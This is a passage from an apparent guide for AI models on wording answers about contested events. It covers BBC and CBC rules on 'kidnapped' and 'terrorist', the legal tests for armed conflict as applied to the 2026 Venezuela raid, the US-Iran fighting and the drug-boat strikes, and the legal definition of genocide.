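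A better criticism is that the memo treats the two governments' words differently. Staff may report the American verb with attribution, but they should avoid the Venezuelan one. The memo doesn't specify whether they should avoid it even in quotations. If so, the BBC's audience would learn what Washington called the operation but not what Maduro and Rodríguez called it, a serious omission in a report on the dispute. The rule is much easier to defend if it applies only to the BBC's own voice. Anyone who adapts it for a model should make its scope explicit, because a model could easily interpret "avoid" as a ban on mentioning the word at all.

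The BBC accepts the related word "kidnapper" in a staff briefing on Israel and the Palestinians, which lists it with "bomber" and "gunman" among the specific words journalists should use for perpetrators, according to Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict*. The dispute over Caracas is about whether the US had any legal power to arrest people there, so its claim to that power doesn't by itself justify treating it differently from Hamas gunmen, who had no such power. A policy that makes this distinction should give the reason, or it will look as if governments get gentler verbs than armed groups.

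### Counting words in three newspapers

For the article, Shupak also searched the news database Factiva and found 223 pieces that mentioned Maduro by name in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post from 3 to 5 January 2026.

| Word, in any form | Pieces containing it | Share of 223 | How the papers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capture" | 166 | 74% | Often without quotation marks |
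| "arrest" | 60 | 27% | Often without quotation marks |
| "kidnap" | 10 | 4% | Only when attributed to representatives of the Venezuelan state |
| "abduct" | 3 | 1% | Only in quotation marks |

The low numbers are the most informative, because a reporter can't have used "kidnapped" in their own voice in an article that doesn't contain the word. At most 13 pieces therefore needed a closer look, and Shupak found that none of them used "kidnap" or "abduct" in the reporter's own voice. This is good evidence that journalists at all three papers avoided both words in the first three days.

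The high numbers are harder to interpret because the search counted a word wherever it appeared in a piece. Some of the 166 will have contained "capture" only in a quotation from Trump or another official. Shupak mentions three articles that quoted Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the raid, asking what would stop other countries if the US could "capture foreign leaders". Likewise, "arrest" would turn up in a sentence about an old arrest warrant or someone else's arrest. And since 166 and 60 add up to 226, at least three of the 223 pieces contained both words.

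The table therefore doesn't show how often the papers used "captured" in their own voice. To find out, someone would have to read the articles and check whether each use was the paper's own wording, attributed to someone else or unrelated in meaning. They would also need to count words such as "seized", "detained" and "removed", for which Shupak gives no figures. If half the articles that used "captured" also used "seized", the coverage would look less one-sided than it does in the table.

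A count also can't show that a word was wrong. Shupak's claim that "abducted" was the accurate verb depends on the legal argument, not on how many of the 223 pieces used it. Nor can a count show why journalists chose their words. They may have deferred to the government, followed a house style like the BBC's, or used the verb in the official announcement because they were in a hurry.

Comparing the words used for similar events involving other countries would help test for bias. Warner's remarks offer a small example. Warner used "capture" for what the US had done, then asked what would stop Vladimir Putin from claiming a right to "abduct" Ukraine's president. None of the three articles commented on the change of verb. This is only one quotation, and Warner was criticising the US raid, but a model could easily make the same switch without anyone noticing.

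Shupak's best point is that the ten articles that did use "kidnap" all credited the word to the Venezuelan state, although a Venezuelan journalist and a US-based historian had used it on the American programme Democracy Now! on the day of the raid. Readers who distrust the Venezuelan government could conclude that nobody else saw the raid as a kidnapping. Each attribution may have been accurate, but together they understated how widely people held that view.

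### The BBC's rule on "terrorist"

The BBC has had a rule about "terrorist" for much longer than it has had one about Maduro. In September 2025 its complaints unit quoted the guideline, under which the term "should only be used with attribution", meaning when a journalist quotes someone or cites their use of it. The unit was ruling on a 15 June broadcast in which a presenter had called Hamas "the terror group". It upheld the complaint because it saw no material difference between that phrase and "terrorist", according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper. Stub notes in *BBC censures staff for calling Hamas a ‘terror group’* that BBC journalists can still report that others have designated an organisation as terrorist.

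The rule became the subject of a national argument after the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, defended it in *Why BBC doesn't call Hamas militants 'terrorists'*. He called "terrorism" a loaded word that people use for groups they morally disapprove of, and argued that the BBC should give audiences the facts and let them decide whom to condemn. He pointed out that the BBC told its broadcasters during the Second World War not to call the Nazis evil or wicked, though they could call them "the enemy". The BBC also resisted heavy pressure from Margaret Thatcher's government over its coverage of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was then bombing Britain.

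These precedents show that the BBC didn't invent the rule to protect Hamas, but not that the rule is right. Simpson's argument also has a gap. In the same article, he says it is reasonable to call the events of 7 October "atrocities", "because that's exactly what they are". "Atrocity" is about as condemnatory as nouns get, and critics make the same argument for "terrorism", that it is simply what happened. So avoiding words that condemn can't be the whole reason for the rule.

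A more convincing reason is that the two words require different evidence. To call a massacre an atrocity, a journalist needs to know what the attackers did to their victims. "Terrorism" usually also implies something about motive, and people disagree about its definition, including whether it can cover attacks on soldiers or violence by states. "Terrorist organisation" makes a broader claim, because it describes a whole group that may also run schools or contest elections. So the case for attribution is stronger for an organisation, or for an attack with an unknown motive, than for a well-documented political attack on civilians. The BBC applies similar caution to all of these. Jewish News reports that the BBC's staff briefing extends the same considerations to "terror attack" and "act of terror".

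Many critics of the rule relied on British law. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, pointed out in October 2023 that the UK has banned Hamas as a terrorist group, so joining it or declaring support for it is a crime. Richardson argued that the BBC should therefore call the attackers terrorists. But a ban is a government's decision, and other governments have their own lists. If the BBC took its vocabulary from the British list, ministers could change what its journalists say by adding or removing a name. The ban is still an important fact, and journalists can state it in their own voice without adopting the label.

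Other objections were about the effect on audiences. Jon Sopel, who had followed the guidelines for years as a BBC journalist, said they were "no longer fit for purpose" and sanitised events, according to the Daily Express' *BBC row erupts as John Simpson fires back*. The BBC, by contrast, argues that "terrorist" can be a barrier to understanding and that journalists should convey the full consequences of an act by describing what happened. Whether a report sanitises an attack depends largely on whether it gives that description. "Gunmen killed people at a music festival" is plainer and more damning than "a terrorist incident took place", and both are better than "militants were involved in clashes".

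The JC also found the BBC breaking its own rule, identifying at least three cases in which BBC News used "terrorist" without attribution, including a December 2019 article that mentioned survivors of the London Bridge and Manchester Arena attacks. Three cases are very few for an organisation that publishes as much as the BBC. Still, if its journalists find the word natural for attacks in Britain but loaded for attacks elsewhere, distance from the victims is affecting their choice. A model trained largely on British and American text could easily pick up the same habit.

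### Canada's exception for 9/11

CBC's rule is close to the BBC's. Brodie Fenlon, its editor-in-chief, wrote in October 2023 that CBC News does not itself designate groups as terrorists or specific acts as terrorism, whatever the region or the events. Its journalists can use the words if they attribute them.

In August 2026, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Basem Boshra, CBC's senior director of journalistic standards, reminded staff not to call them terrorist attacks. The memo leaked, and the director of the FBI, the US ambassador and Canada's Conservative party condemned it, AP reported. On 28 August, Boshra announced that staff could now call 9/11 terrorism without direct attribution. *After criticism, CBC changes policy* (Canadian Press, 2026) describes the change as a response to this criticism. The culture minister, Marc Miller, welcomed the end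 of what he called "pedantic and foolish guidance".

Boshra insisted that CBC had never denied that 9/11 was terrorism and had reported the motives as police, governments and an independent commission had determined them. That is a fair defence of CBC's accuracy, but by 2026 attribution no longer helped anyone judge the claim. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks for political reasons and killed nearly 3,000 people, and no serious investigation disputes this. Still writing "what officials call a terrorist attack" after 25 years suggests a doubt that informed people don't have, which comes close to false balance.

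The memo's suggested wording was worse than leaving out the label. Boshra wrote that "the hijackings led to passenger jet crashes" in Washington, Pennsylvania and Manhattan, according to The Jerusalem Post. Hijackings can lead to accidental crashes, for example if a pilot struggles with an attacker or the plane runs out of fuel, but in New York and Washington the hijackers deliberately flew the planes into buildings full of people. A sentence can do without the word "terrorist" if it states that intention, which is the most important fact about the attacks.

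CBC's exception fixes only the 9/11 case. According to The Jerusalem Post's *CBC revises 9/11 policy after backlash over avoiding 'terrorist attacks' label*, other events will still require attribution. Presumably this includes the 1985 bombing of Air India Flight 182, which killed 329 people, most of them Canadians, and which a Canadian public inquiry examined at length. It's hard to see a principle that separates the two attacks. More likely, CBC made the exception because American officials were angry about 9/11 and an anniversary was coming up. Boshra published the change less than an hour after Canada's public safety minister issued a statement calling 9/11 the deadliest terrorist attack in history. The timing doesn't prove that CBC gave in to the government, but people who already suspected this will have felt vindicated.

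A general exception would have been easier to defend. Journalists could attribute the word while the attacker's identity or motive is uncertain, and use it themselves once a court or an independent inquiry has established both and no serious dispute remains. The same reason would then apply to New York, Air India and any future attack. Editors would still need to use judgement in borderline cases, such as when a court's independence is in doubt, but they could change a word when the evidence changed, without waiting for a row.

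### When attribution informs a reader

Attribution is most useful when the speaker's identity helps readers judge the claim. The Washington Post quoted Geoffrey Corn, a former senior legal adviser to the US Army, as saying that the Venezuela operation lacked any "plausible legal basis". Readers can consider that Corn knows military law and has no obvious reason to favour Maduro. The same article reported Corn's view that an unlawful capture would not save Maduro from trial, because American courts have long rejected that defence. Readers learn more about Maduro's legal position from these two statements than from either "captured" or "kidnapped".

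Attribution is less useful when the speaker is a party to the dispute and the writer consults nobody else. The BBC memo's example, a sentence reporting that the US had announced Maduro's capture, is accurate, but a report that stops there still passes on the US government's framing, even though it names the source. Including the word Rodríguez used would help. Saying whether Venezuela had consented would help more, because it would give readers more to reason with than two officials' preferred words.

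Boshra's policy of attributing causes and motives to "officials and experts" has a similar weakness. Police are often the best source available after a bombing by unknown attackers, but when a government has carried out an operation, its officials are defending their own conduct. "Officials said" then makes a self-interested claim sound like a finding. A writer can avoid this by naming the government and, where it matters, stating its interest in the claim.

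Attributing a claim to a particular speaker can also make it look weaker than it is. After 7 October, the BBC presenter Nick Robinson referred to Hamas as "the group he calls terrorists", where "he" was Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A columnist whose article appeared on AOL objected that this made the label sound questionable or a matter of taste. The objection was fair, because although Robinson's words were true and followed the BBC's rule, they credited the label to one of Hamas's enemies when Britain and many other governments had formally adopted it. "Hamas, which the UK and US ban as a terrorist organisation" also follows the rule and is much more informative.

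The Israeli experiment on "economic terrorism" suggested that a label may influence people even when it is carefully attributed. An answer that repeats an official's word in every paragraph, each time with "according to", may therefore spread the word almost as effectively as one that asserts it. It's usually enough to report once who uses the term and why, and then go back to "the raid" or "the attack".

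## Applying the legal tests for armed conflict

When a word such as "terrorist" is in dispute, a writer can report who uses it and describe the event. "Armed conflict" is a legal category with widely accepted tests, so a writer who knows the facts can often go further and work out whether it applies, whatever the governments involved call the fighting.

The classification affects when a state may lawfully kill. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters simply because they are enemy fighters. Outside one, a state has to treat suspects much as the police would, and may kill them only to stop a grave and immediate threat. Governments therefore have reasons to claim an armed conflict in some cases and deny one in others, and the US did both in 2025 and 2026.

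### Why the Geneva Conventions say "armed conflict"

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 are four treaties that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, and every state has ratified them. Earlier law relied on declarations of war, which gave governments an incentive to deny being at war. The drafters of 1949 chose the term "armed conflict" to make such denials harder. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners of war and promotes the Conventions, explained the choice in 1952, writing that a state that attacked another could always pretend to be "merely engaging in a police action". The ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) quotes this passage and sets out the organisation's current tests.

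The Conventions don't define "armed conflict". The ICRC says the omission was deliberate, because leaving the term open helped keep politics out of the question and let the law adapt to new kinds of fighting. A formal declaration of war still brings the Conventions into effect, even if there is no fighting. Governments hardly ever issue one now, so whether the Conventions apply usually depends on the facts on the ground.

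No central authority classifies conflicts. Each party has to decide which law governs its own operations, and the ICRC makes a separate assessment for its work. It usually shares its conclusion with the parties and the public, but in exceptional cases it does not, so its silence about a conflict proves little. International courts have also classified conflicts, mostly in criminal trials held years after the fighting.

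A chatbot therefore has no official list to consult. If the facts are clear and the test is simple, it can state the classification in its own voice. If lawyers disagree about a step in the argument, it should say who has reached which conclusion.

### Fighting between states

Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between states, even if one of them doesn't recognise a state of war. The usual definition of armed conflict comes from a 1995 decision by the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for war crimes. The judges held that an armed conflict exists whenever there is "a resort to armed force between States".

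That definition has no minimum level of violence. The ICRC has held since 1952 that neither the length of the fighting nor the number of deaths matters, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes the same view. The word "between" in the definition means only that one state is using force against another, so the conflict begins with the first attack, whether or not the victim responds.

Just Security's *Is the United States (Still) at War?* (2026), an explainer from an American online journal of law and national security, shows how little it takes to start an international armed conflict. An army starts one if it crosses a border and takes control of territory, even without firing. A navy starts one if it enforces a blockade, as does a state that attacks a merchant ship because of the flag it flies. Capturing a single member of another country's armed forces is probably enough too.

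The force has to be a hostile act by a state. Accidents don't count, nor does violence by private citizens or by a soldier acting without authority. Selling weapons to one side doesn't make the seller a party to the conflict. If a coast guard meets resistance when it boards a foreign vessel suspected of illegal fishing, the clash may remain a police matter. Lawyers haven't settled whether a cyberattack that only disables computers would qualify.

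The low threshold follows from the purpose of the Conventions. A pilot shot down in the first hour of fighting needs the same protection as one shot down in the fifth year, but would not have it if the law applied only once the fighting became serious.

A government's consent can change the classification. Suppose one country bombs a militia on another country's territory. If the second country's government agreed to the bombing, the two states aren't in conflict with each other. Without that consent, the ICRC considers the bombing an international armed conflict between them, even when the attacker insists it has no quarrel with the government. The ICRC acknowledges that some lawyers disagree.

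A state can also fight through a proxy. An armed group's violence counts as the state's own if the state has "overall control" of the group, which means helping to plan or coordinate its military activity as well as providing money and weapons. Iran supports the Houthis in Yemen, for example, but according to an article in Just Security, the public evidence doesn't show enough control to turn the American strikes on the Houthis in 2025 into a conflict with Iran.

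Occupation is an international armed conflict even if nobody resists. The ICRC considers a territory occupied when three conditions all hold: foreign troops are present without the consent of the local government that was effectively in place when they invaded, that government can no longer exercise its powers to any substantial degree, and the foreign troops are in a position to exercise authority instead. The occupation ends when any one of these conditions stops being true.

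### Fighting that involves an armed group

The threshold is much higher when at least one side is not a state. Several delegations at the 1949 negotiations wanted to keep riots and banditry out of the Conventions, and Article 3, the only article written for these conflicts, left the boundary vague. The Tadić judges also set a test for these conflicts, requiring "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Later courts have treated this as two conditions, the organisation of the group and the intensity of the violence.

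The ICRC lists these signs that a group is organised enough:

- a command structure and disciplinary rules
- a headquarters
- control of some territory
- access to weapons, recruits and military training
- a unified strategy and the use of military tactics
- the ability to plan and carry out operations, including moving and supplying troops
- the ability to speak with one voice and to make agreements such as ceasefires.

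Its signs of sufficient intensity are:

- the number, length and severity of clashes
- the types of weapons and equipment
- the number and calibre of munitions fired
- how many people, and what kinds of forces, are fighting
- how many people the fighting has killed, wounded or displaced, or left missing
- the extent of the destruction
- the number of civilians fleeing
- the involvement of the UN Security Council.

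None of these is essential, and the ICRC attaches no numbers to them, so there is no set number of deaths that makes an armed conflict. An article in Just Security offers a rule of thumb, that the violence must generally exceed what the police can handle. Judges and the ICRC look mainly at how severe the violence is, even though the word "protracted" suggests a minimum duration. A short burst of very heavy fighting could be enough, though the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be.

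Investigators often can't observe directly how an armed group is organised, so the ICRC accepts some indirect evidence. If a group has fought a series of large, coordinated battles, it presumably has commanders and a supply of weapons. But organisation and intensity remain separate requirements, and no amount of one can make up for the complete absence of the other.

A criminal cartel can be a party to an armed conflict just as a revolutionary movement can, because the group's motives are irrelevant. A Just Security article mentions very violent conflicts with cartels in Colombia and Mexico. The group also doesn't have to shoot back in every clash, since one-sided violence counts towards intensity if the group is organised. Lawyers normally assess each group separately. The ICRC would add together the violence of several groups only if they coordinate closely, for example by dividing up tasks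 or mounting joint operations, and not merely because they share an enemy.

### How conflicts end in law

An armed conflict between states can begin instantly but takes much longer to end. The states can sign a peace treaty or a permanent armistice, but more often the conflict ends without either, through what lawyers call a "general close of military operations". This requires an end to the shooting and to any troop movements and rearmament that suggest it will start again. The ICRC's criterion is whether observers can reasonably conclude that fighting is unlikely to resume.

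A ceasefire only suspends the fighting. A president can't end a conflict by announcing that it's over, although the announcement is evidence of what one side intends. Some obligations also outlast the conflict. For example, the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war until they are released and returned home.

Conflicts with armed groups end when one party ceases to exist or when the clashes stop with no real risk that they will resume. The ICRC looks for signs such as a peace agreement that the parties are carrying out, the disarmament of fighters, the end of a state of emergency and a lengthening period without violence. A quiet month doesn't end the conflict, even if the violence falls below the level needed to start one. Otherwise the applicable law would change with each lull, and neither fighters nor prisoners would know which rules to follow or rely on.

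Deciding that a conflict has legally ended therefore requires predicting whether the fighting will resume, as well as describing what has happened. Two lawyers who agree about past events can disagree about that prediction, and so about whether the conflict is over.

### The raid on Venezuela

US officials presented the operation of 3 January 2026 as an arrest. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, called it "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments", according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro’s Capture Was Not a Legal “Law Enforcement Operation”* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as an FBI-led arrest, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The U.S. Strikes Against Venezuela and the Credibility of the Anti-Aggression Norm* (2026). These descriptions are very close to the "police action" label that the ICRC had warned about in 1952.

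The operation easily meets the test for an armed conflict between states. American forces bombed a military base in another country and took away its head of state, without the agreement of the government that controlled the territory. A Just Security article says this "unambiguously" triggered an international armed conflict. The purpose was to bring a defendant to court, but the test doesn't consider motives. An article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, says that treating the operation as law enforcement confuses a law enforcement objective with a law enforcement operation. It also rejects the administration's comparison with the 1989 US invasion of Panama, in which troops captured the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, because that was an international armed conflict too.

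The administration's own lawyers had agreed before the raid that it would be an armed conflict. On 23 December 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law from within the Justice Department, completed a 22-page opinion on the plan. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the department released a heavily redacted version on 13 January. An analysis published by the Church of the Brethren, an American denomination, quotes the lawyers' concession that "the proposed operation will constitute an armed conflict under international law". Waltz's phrase therefore describes how the government wanted people to see the raid, and is poor evidence of how its lawyers classified it.

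In *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?* (2026), Eugene Kontorovich, a legal scholar at the conservative Heritage Foundation, defends the operation on different grounds. He argues that an intervention doesn't violate a country's sovereignty if its government consents, and points out that the US had recognised the opposition politician Edmundo González, not Maduro, since the Biden administration. If González could consent on Venezuela's behalf, the argument would affect whether the raid counts as an armed conflict between the two states, as well as whether it was lawful, because the states would not be hostile to each other.

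But González didn't control Venezuela. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, explains in a related context that a government's status under international law depends on effective control, not on recognition by other governments. If foreign recognition were enough, any state could make an invasion consensual by first recognising a friendly exile. Kontorovich acknowledges that scholars "overwhelmingly" assume the raid violated Venezuela's sovereignty. Kontorovich also calls the raid an "abduction", so using that word doesn't reliably show that a writer opposes the raid.

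The Just Security article argues that the conflict is over. The fighting stopped almost immediately and American forces left Venezuela. For a while, the US Navy kept intercepting oil tankers and the administration threatened further attacks, which left some doubt about whether the conflict had ended. But in March the American embassy in Caracas reopened and the two governments agreed to restore diplomatic relations, and by May renewed fighting looked very unlikely.

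Maduro's legal status may have outlasted the conflict. Axios' *Is the U.S. at war with Venezuela?* (2026) notes that the Geneva Conventions might protect him as a prisoner of war, in which case they would govern the conditions of his detention. This is one reason the distinction between an arrest and an armed conflict matters legally.

### The fighting between the US and Iran

Nobody seriously disputes that the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 was part of an international armed conflict, but people disagree about when it began and whether it has ended. US officials have taken several positions.

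On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, published the government's fullest account, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It calls the campaign "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict with Iran". Rubinstein says the conflict had lasted for years, and at the very least since June 2025, when American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. He considers the ceasefire that followed only a pause, because all the parties kept planning for further fighting in case negotiations failed.

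Eleven days after Rubinstein called the conflict ongoing, Trump notified Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", and on 5 May Rubio said the operation was over. But on 4 May US Central Command had announced that Iran was firing cruise missiles and drones at ships under American protection. On 6 May an American jet disabled the rudder of an Iranian-flagged tanker with cannon fire, and the next day the two sides exchanged fire in the Strait of Hormuz.

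A Just Security article concluded that the armed conflict was continuing, despite US claims that it had ended. The US blockade alone was enough to show this, because a state can lawfully maintain a blockade only during an armed conflict.

The same facts hold in December. The US and Iran signed a memorandum in June that aimed to end the war, but talks have stalled, and ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two sides have continued to exchange strikes while the US enforces its blockade. The fighting is much less intense than it was in March, which might affect whether an editor still writes "war" but does not change the legal classification.

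The months between June 2025 and February 2026 are harder to classify. Just Security's author, who rejects much of what the administration says about Venezuela and the boats, finds Rubinstein's reading of this period fair and is persuaded "with the benefit of hindsight" that the conflict never stopped. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer now at the International Crisis Group, disagrees. In his reply, *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026), he points out that Trump had declared an "Official END" to the war in June 2025. In October 2025 the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that the president had ended. Rubinstein's statement that no party had declared an end to hostilities is hard to reconcile with either announcement.

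The legal test is whether fighting was likely to resume, so the announcements don't settle whether the conflict had ended. Fighting did resume, but nobody answering the question in October 2025 could have known that it would. The accurate answer then was that the bombing had stopped, the president had declared the war over, and the conflict might not have ended in law.

### The strikes on alleged drug boats

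Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says carry drugs. A Just Security analysis of the Venezuela raid counted 35 strikes and at least 115 deaths by the beginning of January 2026. By 11 May there had been 58 strikes and 193 deaths. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) describes an attack on 30 November as the 73rd disclosed strike, and gives death tolls of at least 246 from AP and at least 249 from UPI. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports that a strike on 5 December killed two more people, bringing the toll to at least 248.

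The administration has told Congress and the UN Security Council that it is in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels. Officials call the dead "narco-terrorists". After the November strike, the military did not give the names or nationalities of those killed, and AP reports that the administration has offered little evidence for its claims about the people it has killed.

The claim of armed conflict has to pass the test for armed groups, and the organisation requirement is hard to meet. Some of the groups have weapons and a hierarchy, but a Just Security article argues that they use these for crime, whereas the law requires a group that can direct military violence at a state. None of the groups had shown any significant ability or desire to fight back.

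This distinction does not make motive part of the test, though a defender of the strikes could object that it does. A cartel that fields armed units to drive the police out of a province meets the test even if it only wants to make money. The test depends on whether a group can conduct military operations, and a crew carrying cocaine in a speedboat is little evidence that the group behind it can.

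The campaign was also not intense enough at the start, when the US was killing a few people at a time in occasional strikes. The death toll has since grown considerably. Casualties are one of the ICRC's indicators of intensity, and one-sided violence counts, so the government could argue that the campaign now meets the test. The Just Security article anticipates this and argues that lawyers assess intensity separately for each group, and the deaths are spread over an unknown number of groups. If deaths alone were enough, a state that killed people unlawfully could also make later killings lawful by continuing for long enough, but the separate requirement of organisation prevents this.

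The location is another obstacle to the government's claim. In the ICRC's view, a conflict with an armed group is tied to the territory of the state where the fighting takes place and can spill over only into neighbouring territory, so a state and a group cannot be in a single worldwide conflict. A Just Security article takes the view that such conflicts can cross borders more freely but still rejects the claim, so the case against it doesn't depend on the ICRC's narrower view.

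The administration has weakened its position by making several arguments at once. According to Lawfare, it has maintained from the start that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, is an agent of Maduro's government. If Maduro's government had overall control of the gang's attacks, the conflict would have been an international armed conflict with Venezuela, which is a different category from the one the US reported to Congress. The theory also can't easily explain strikes in late 2026, long after the US removed Maduro and restored relations with Caracas. The International Bar Association's *The new age of aggression* quotes a similar objection to the shifting accounts of the Venezuela operations from Federica D'Alessandra, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who says the operations can't be both law enforcement and a non-international armed conflict.

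The case that the government has made in public, which is all that outside lawyers can assess, is weak. It may have a better argument that it hasn't published. Another Just Security article noted that the government had still not released its legal opinion on the boats when it released the Venezuela opinion in January. A fair answer would attribute the claim of armed conflict to the US government, say that many international lawyers reject it, and give the lack of an organised armed group as the main reason.

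### Where the law and ordinary usage part

The legal test and ordinary usage largely agree about the US-Iran fighting since February 2026. In the other cases they can differ, with the legal test sometimes broader than ordinary usage and sometimes narrower.

| Case | In international law | In ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|
| Raid on Venezuela, January 2026 | International armed conflict, now over | A raid, not a war |
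| US bombing of Iran, June 2025 | International armed conflict from the first strike | Disputed; AP said the US "intervened" in a war |
| US-Iran fighting since February 2026 | International armed conflict, still continuing | A war, though people differ about whether it has ended |
| Strikes on alleged drug boats | Probably no armed conflict | "War" mainly in the language of officials |

An event can legally be an armed conflict even if it is too small or brief for most people to call it a war. A single missile fired at another country's warship is enough, even if that country's government decides not to respond. An editor who followed AP's criteria would hesitate to call that a war. Both the editor and a lawyer who calls it an armed conflict can be correct, because the two terms serve different purposes.

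Politicians also declare war on drugs, crime and poverty without creating an armed conflict. The metaphor causes confusion with drugs because the US has used missiles in its war on them. Rubio said in January that the US was "at war against drug trafficking organizations", not with Venezuela, according to Axios. Under the legal tests, the US was in an armed conflict with Venezuela and probably wasn't in one with the traffickers.

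Lawyers add to the confusion when they use "war" as a synonym for "armed conflict". A Just Security article concludes that the US was "briefly at war" with Venezuela, which is correct in that sense but would mislead most readers who aren't lawyers. A model that finds this sentence in a search shouldn't repeat it without explanation. It could instead say, "Under international law, the raid started an armed conflict between the two countries, although the fighting ended almost at once", which conveys the same conclusion without suggesting a long campaign.

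"Armed conflict" can mislead too, because it sounds like a euphemism. Someone who asks whether the US is at war with Iran and is told only that there is "an armed conflict" may think the AI is avoiding the word "war". Both terms are accurate for Iran, so the AI can say "war" and add the legal classification if the person needs it.

### Classification and lawfulness

Whether an armed conflict exists is a separate legal question from whether anyone was entitled to start it, which falls under the law on the resort to force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, and the main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council. An aggressor and a country defending itself are parties to the same armed conflict, and international humanitarian law binds both.

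The law is designed to protect people whether or not their side has a just cause. If protection depended on the cause, each side would deny it to the other's prisoners. The ICRC says that its classifications neither legitimise nor condemn a party.

The dispute over Rubinstein's statement shows what happens when the two questions are treated as one. Rubinstein argued that because the conflict with Iran had never ended, the US did not have to show again in February that force was necessary and proportionate. Rubinstein denied that this confused the two bodies of law, and said the US would meet both requirements anyway because of the scale of the Iranian threat.

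Finucane replies that the threshold for an armed conflict is far too low to support such a conclusion. If capturing one soldier can start an armed conflict, a state could hold a single prisoner for years and then claim a right to bomb without new justification. Finucane also points to Ukraine, where Russia had been in an armed conflict since 2014. Nobody would argue that this made the full-scale invasion of 2022 lawful.

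Rubinstein relies mainly on a 2016 speech by a predecessor, Brian Egan, who said that a state already fighting an armed group in lawful self-defence need not reassess before each action whether an attack is imminent. Finucane notes that Egan was speaking only about imminence, and that a US government document from the same year kept the requirements of necessity and proportionality during a conflict. Finucane's argument is stronger on this point. There is a larger dispute over whether Iran's earlier attacks gave the US or Israel a right of self-defence at all, and Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* answers critics who call the campaign unlawful. A model can state as fact that the US and Iran are in an armed conflict, but it should attribute conclusions about who had the right to use force.

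Whether a country fights lawfully is a separate question from whether it had the right to use force, so a country that is lawfully defending itself can still commit war crimes, and an aggressor's soldiers can obey every rule about prisoners.

### The War Powers Resolution

American arguments about whether the country is "at war" are often about Congress's constitutional power to declare war and the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sets a 60-day limit on keeping American forces in hostilities that Congress has not authorised. These domestic rules divide power between the president and Congress and do not affect whether the Geneva Conventions apply.

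In the Justice Department's opinion on Venezuela, government lawyers accepted that the raid would be an armed conflict under international law but wrote that it would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense", according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). The two statements are compatible because they apply different tests. Quoting only the second can make it seem that the lawyers found no armed conflict.

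The constitutional conclusion can itself be disputed. The Star's *Explainer-Was the US capture of Venezuela's president legal?* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had told Vanity Fair that "some activity on land" in Venezuela would need approval from Congress. Rubio later said the administration hadn't notified Congress beforehand.

The domestic deadline helps to explain the government's shifting language on Iran. Trump's letter declaring that hostilities had "terminated" came on 2 May, 63 days after the bombing began and around the time the 60-day limit would have expired. Under that limit, the administration needed the fighting to be over. Eleven days earlier, to justify the attack under the UN Charter, it had claimed that the conflict was an old one that was still going on. Finucane points out that if the US had been fighting Iran continuously since June 2025 without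 authorisation from Congress, the 60 days had run out long before the February attack.

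## Using words that state a crime or an unlawful seizure of power

"War" mostly describes how much fighting there is, but "genocide", "coup" and "insurrection" also involve a claim about someone's purpose or about the law. A satellite photograph can show that soldiers burned a village, but not whether they meant to destroy the people who lived there. Official rulings on these words can also conflict, because courts, UN investigators, legislatures and foreign ministries issue them years apart and using different tests.

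### The legal definition of genocide

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer, coined "genocide" in 1944, partly in response to the Nazi murder of the Jews. The legal definition comes from the Genocide Convention of 1948, and the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* divides it into two elements. The mental element is an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The physical element is any one of five acts:

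- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- taking measures to prevent births in the group
- forcibly moving the group's children to another group.

The definition of genocide sets no minimum number of deaths, and Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, notes that in principle it requires no killing. In other ways it is narrower than most people expect, since it excludes political groups. An attacker who wants to scatter a group or erase its culture, without physically destroying it, lacks the required intent. The attacker must also choose the victims because they belong to the group, and if the aim is to destroy only part of the group, that part must be substantial.

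A government could therefore murder a hundred thousand political opponents without committing genocide in law. That would normally be a crime against humanity, a separate category for widespread or systematic attacks on civilians. *When to Refer to a Situation as “Genocide”*, a guidance note for UN officials from the UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect, stresses that international law has no established ranking of these crimes by gravity. Many readers assume that genocide ranks highest, so stating only that no court has found genocide can sound like an acquittal. The answer should also report the crimes that investigators did find.

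### How judges establish intent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, decides whether a state has broken the Convention. The court requires "fully conclusive" evidence. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, argues in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this standard is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

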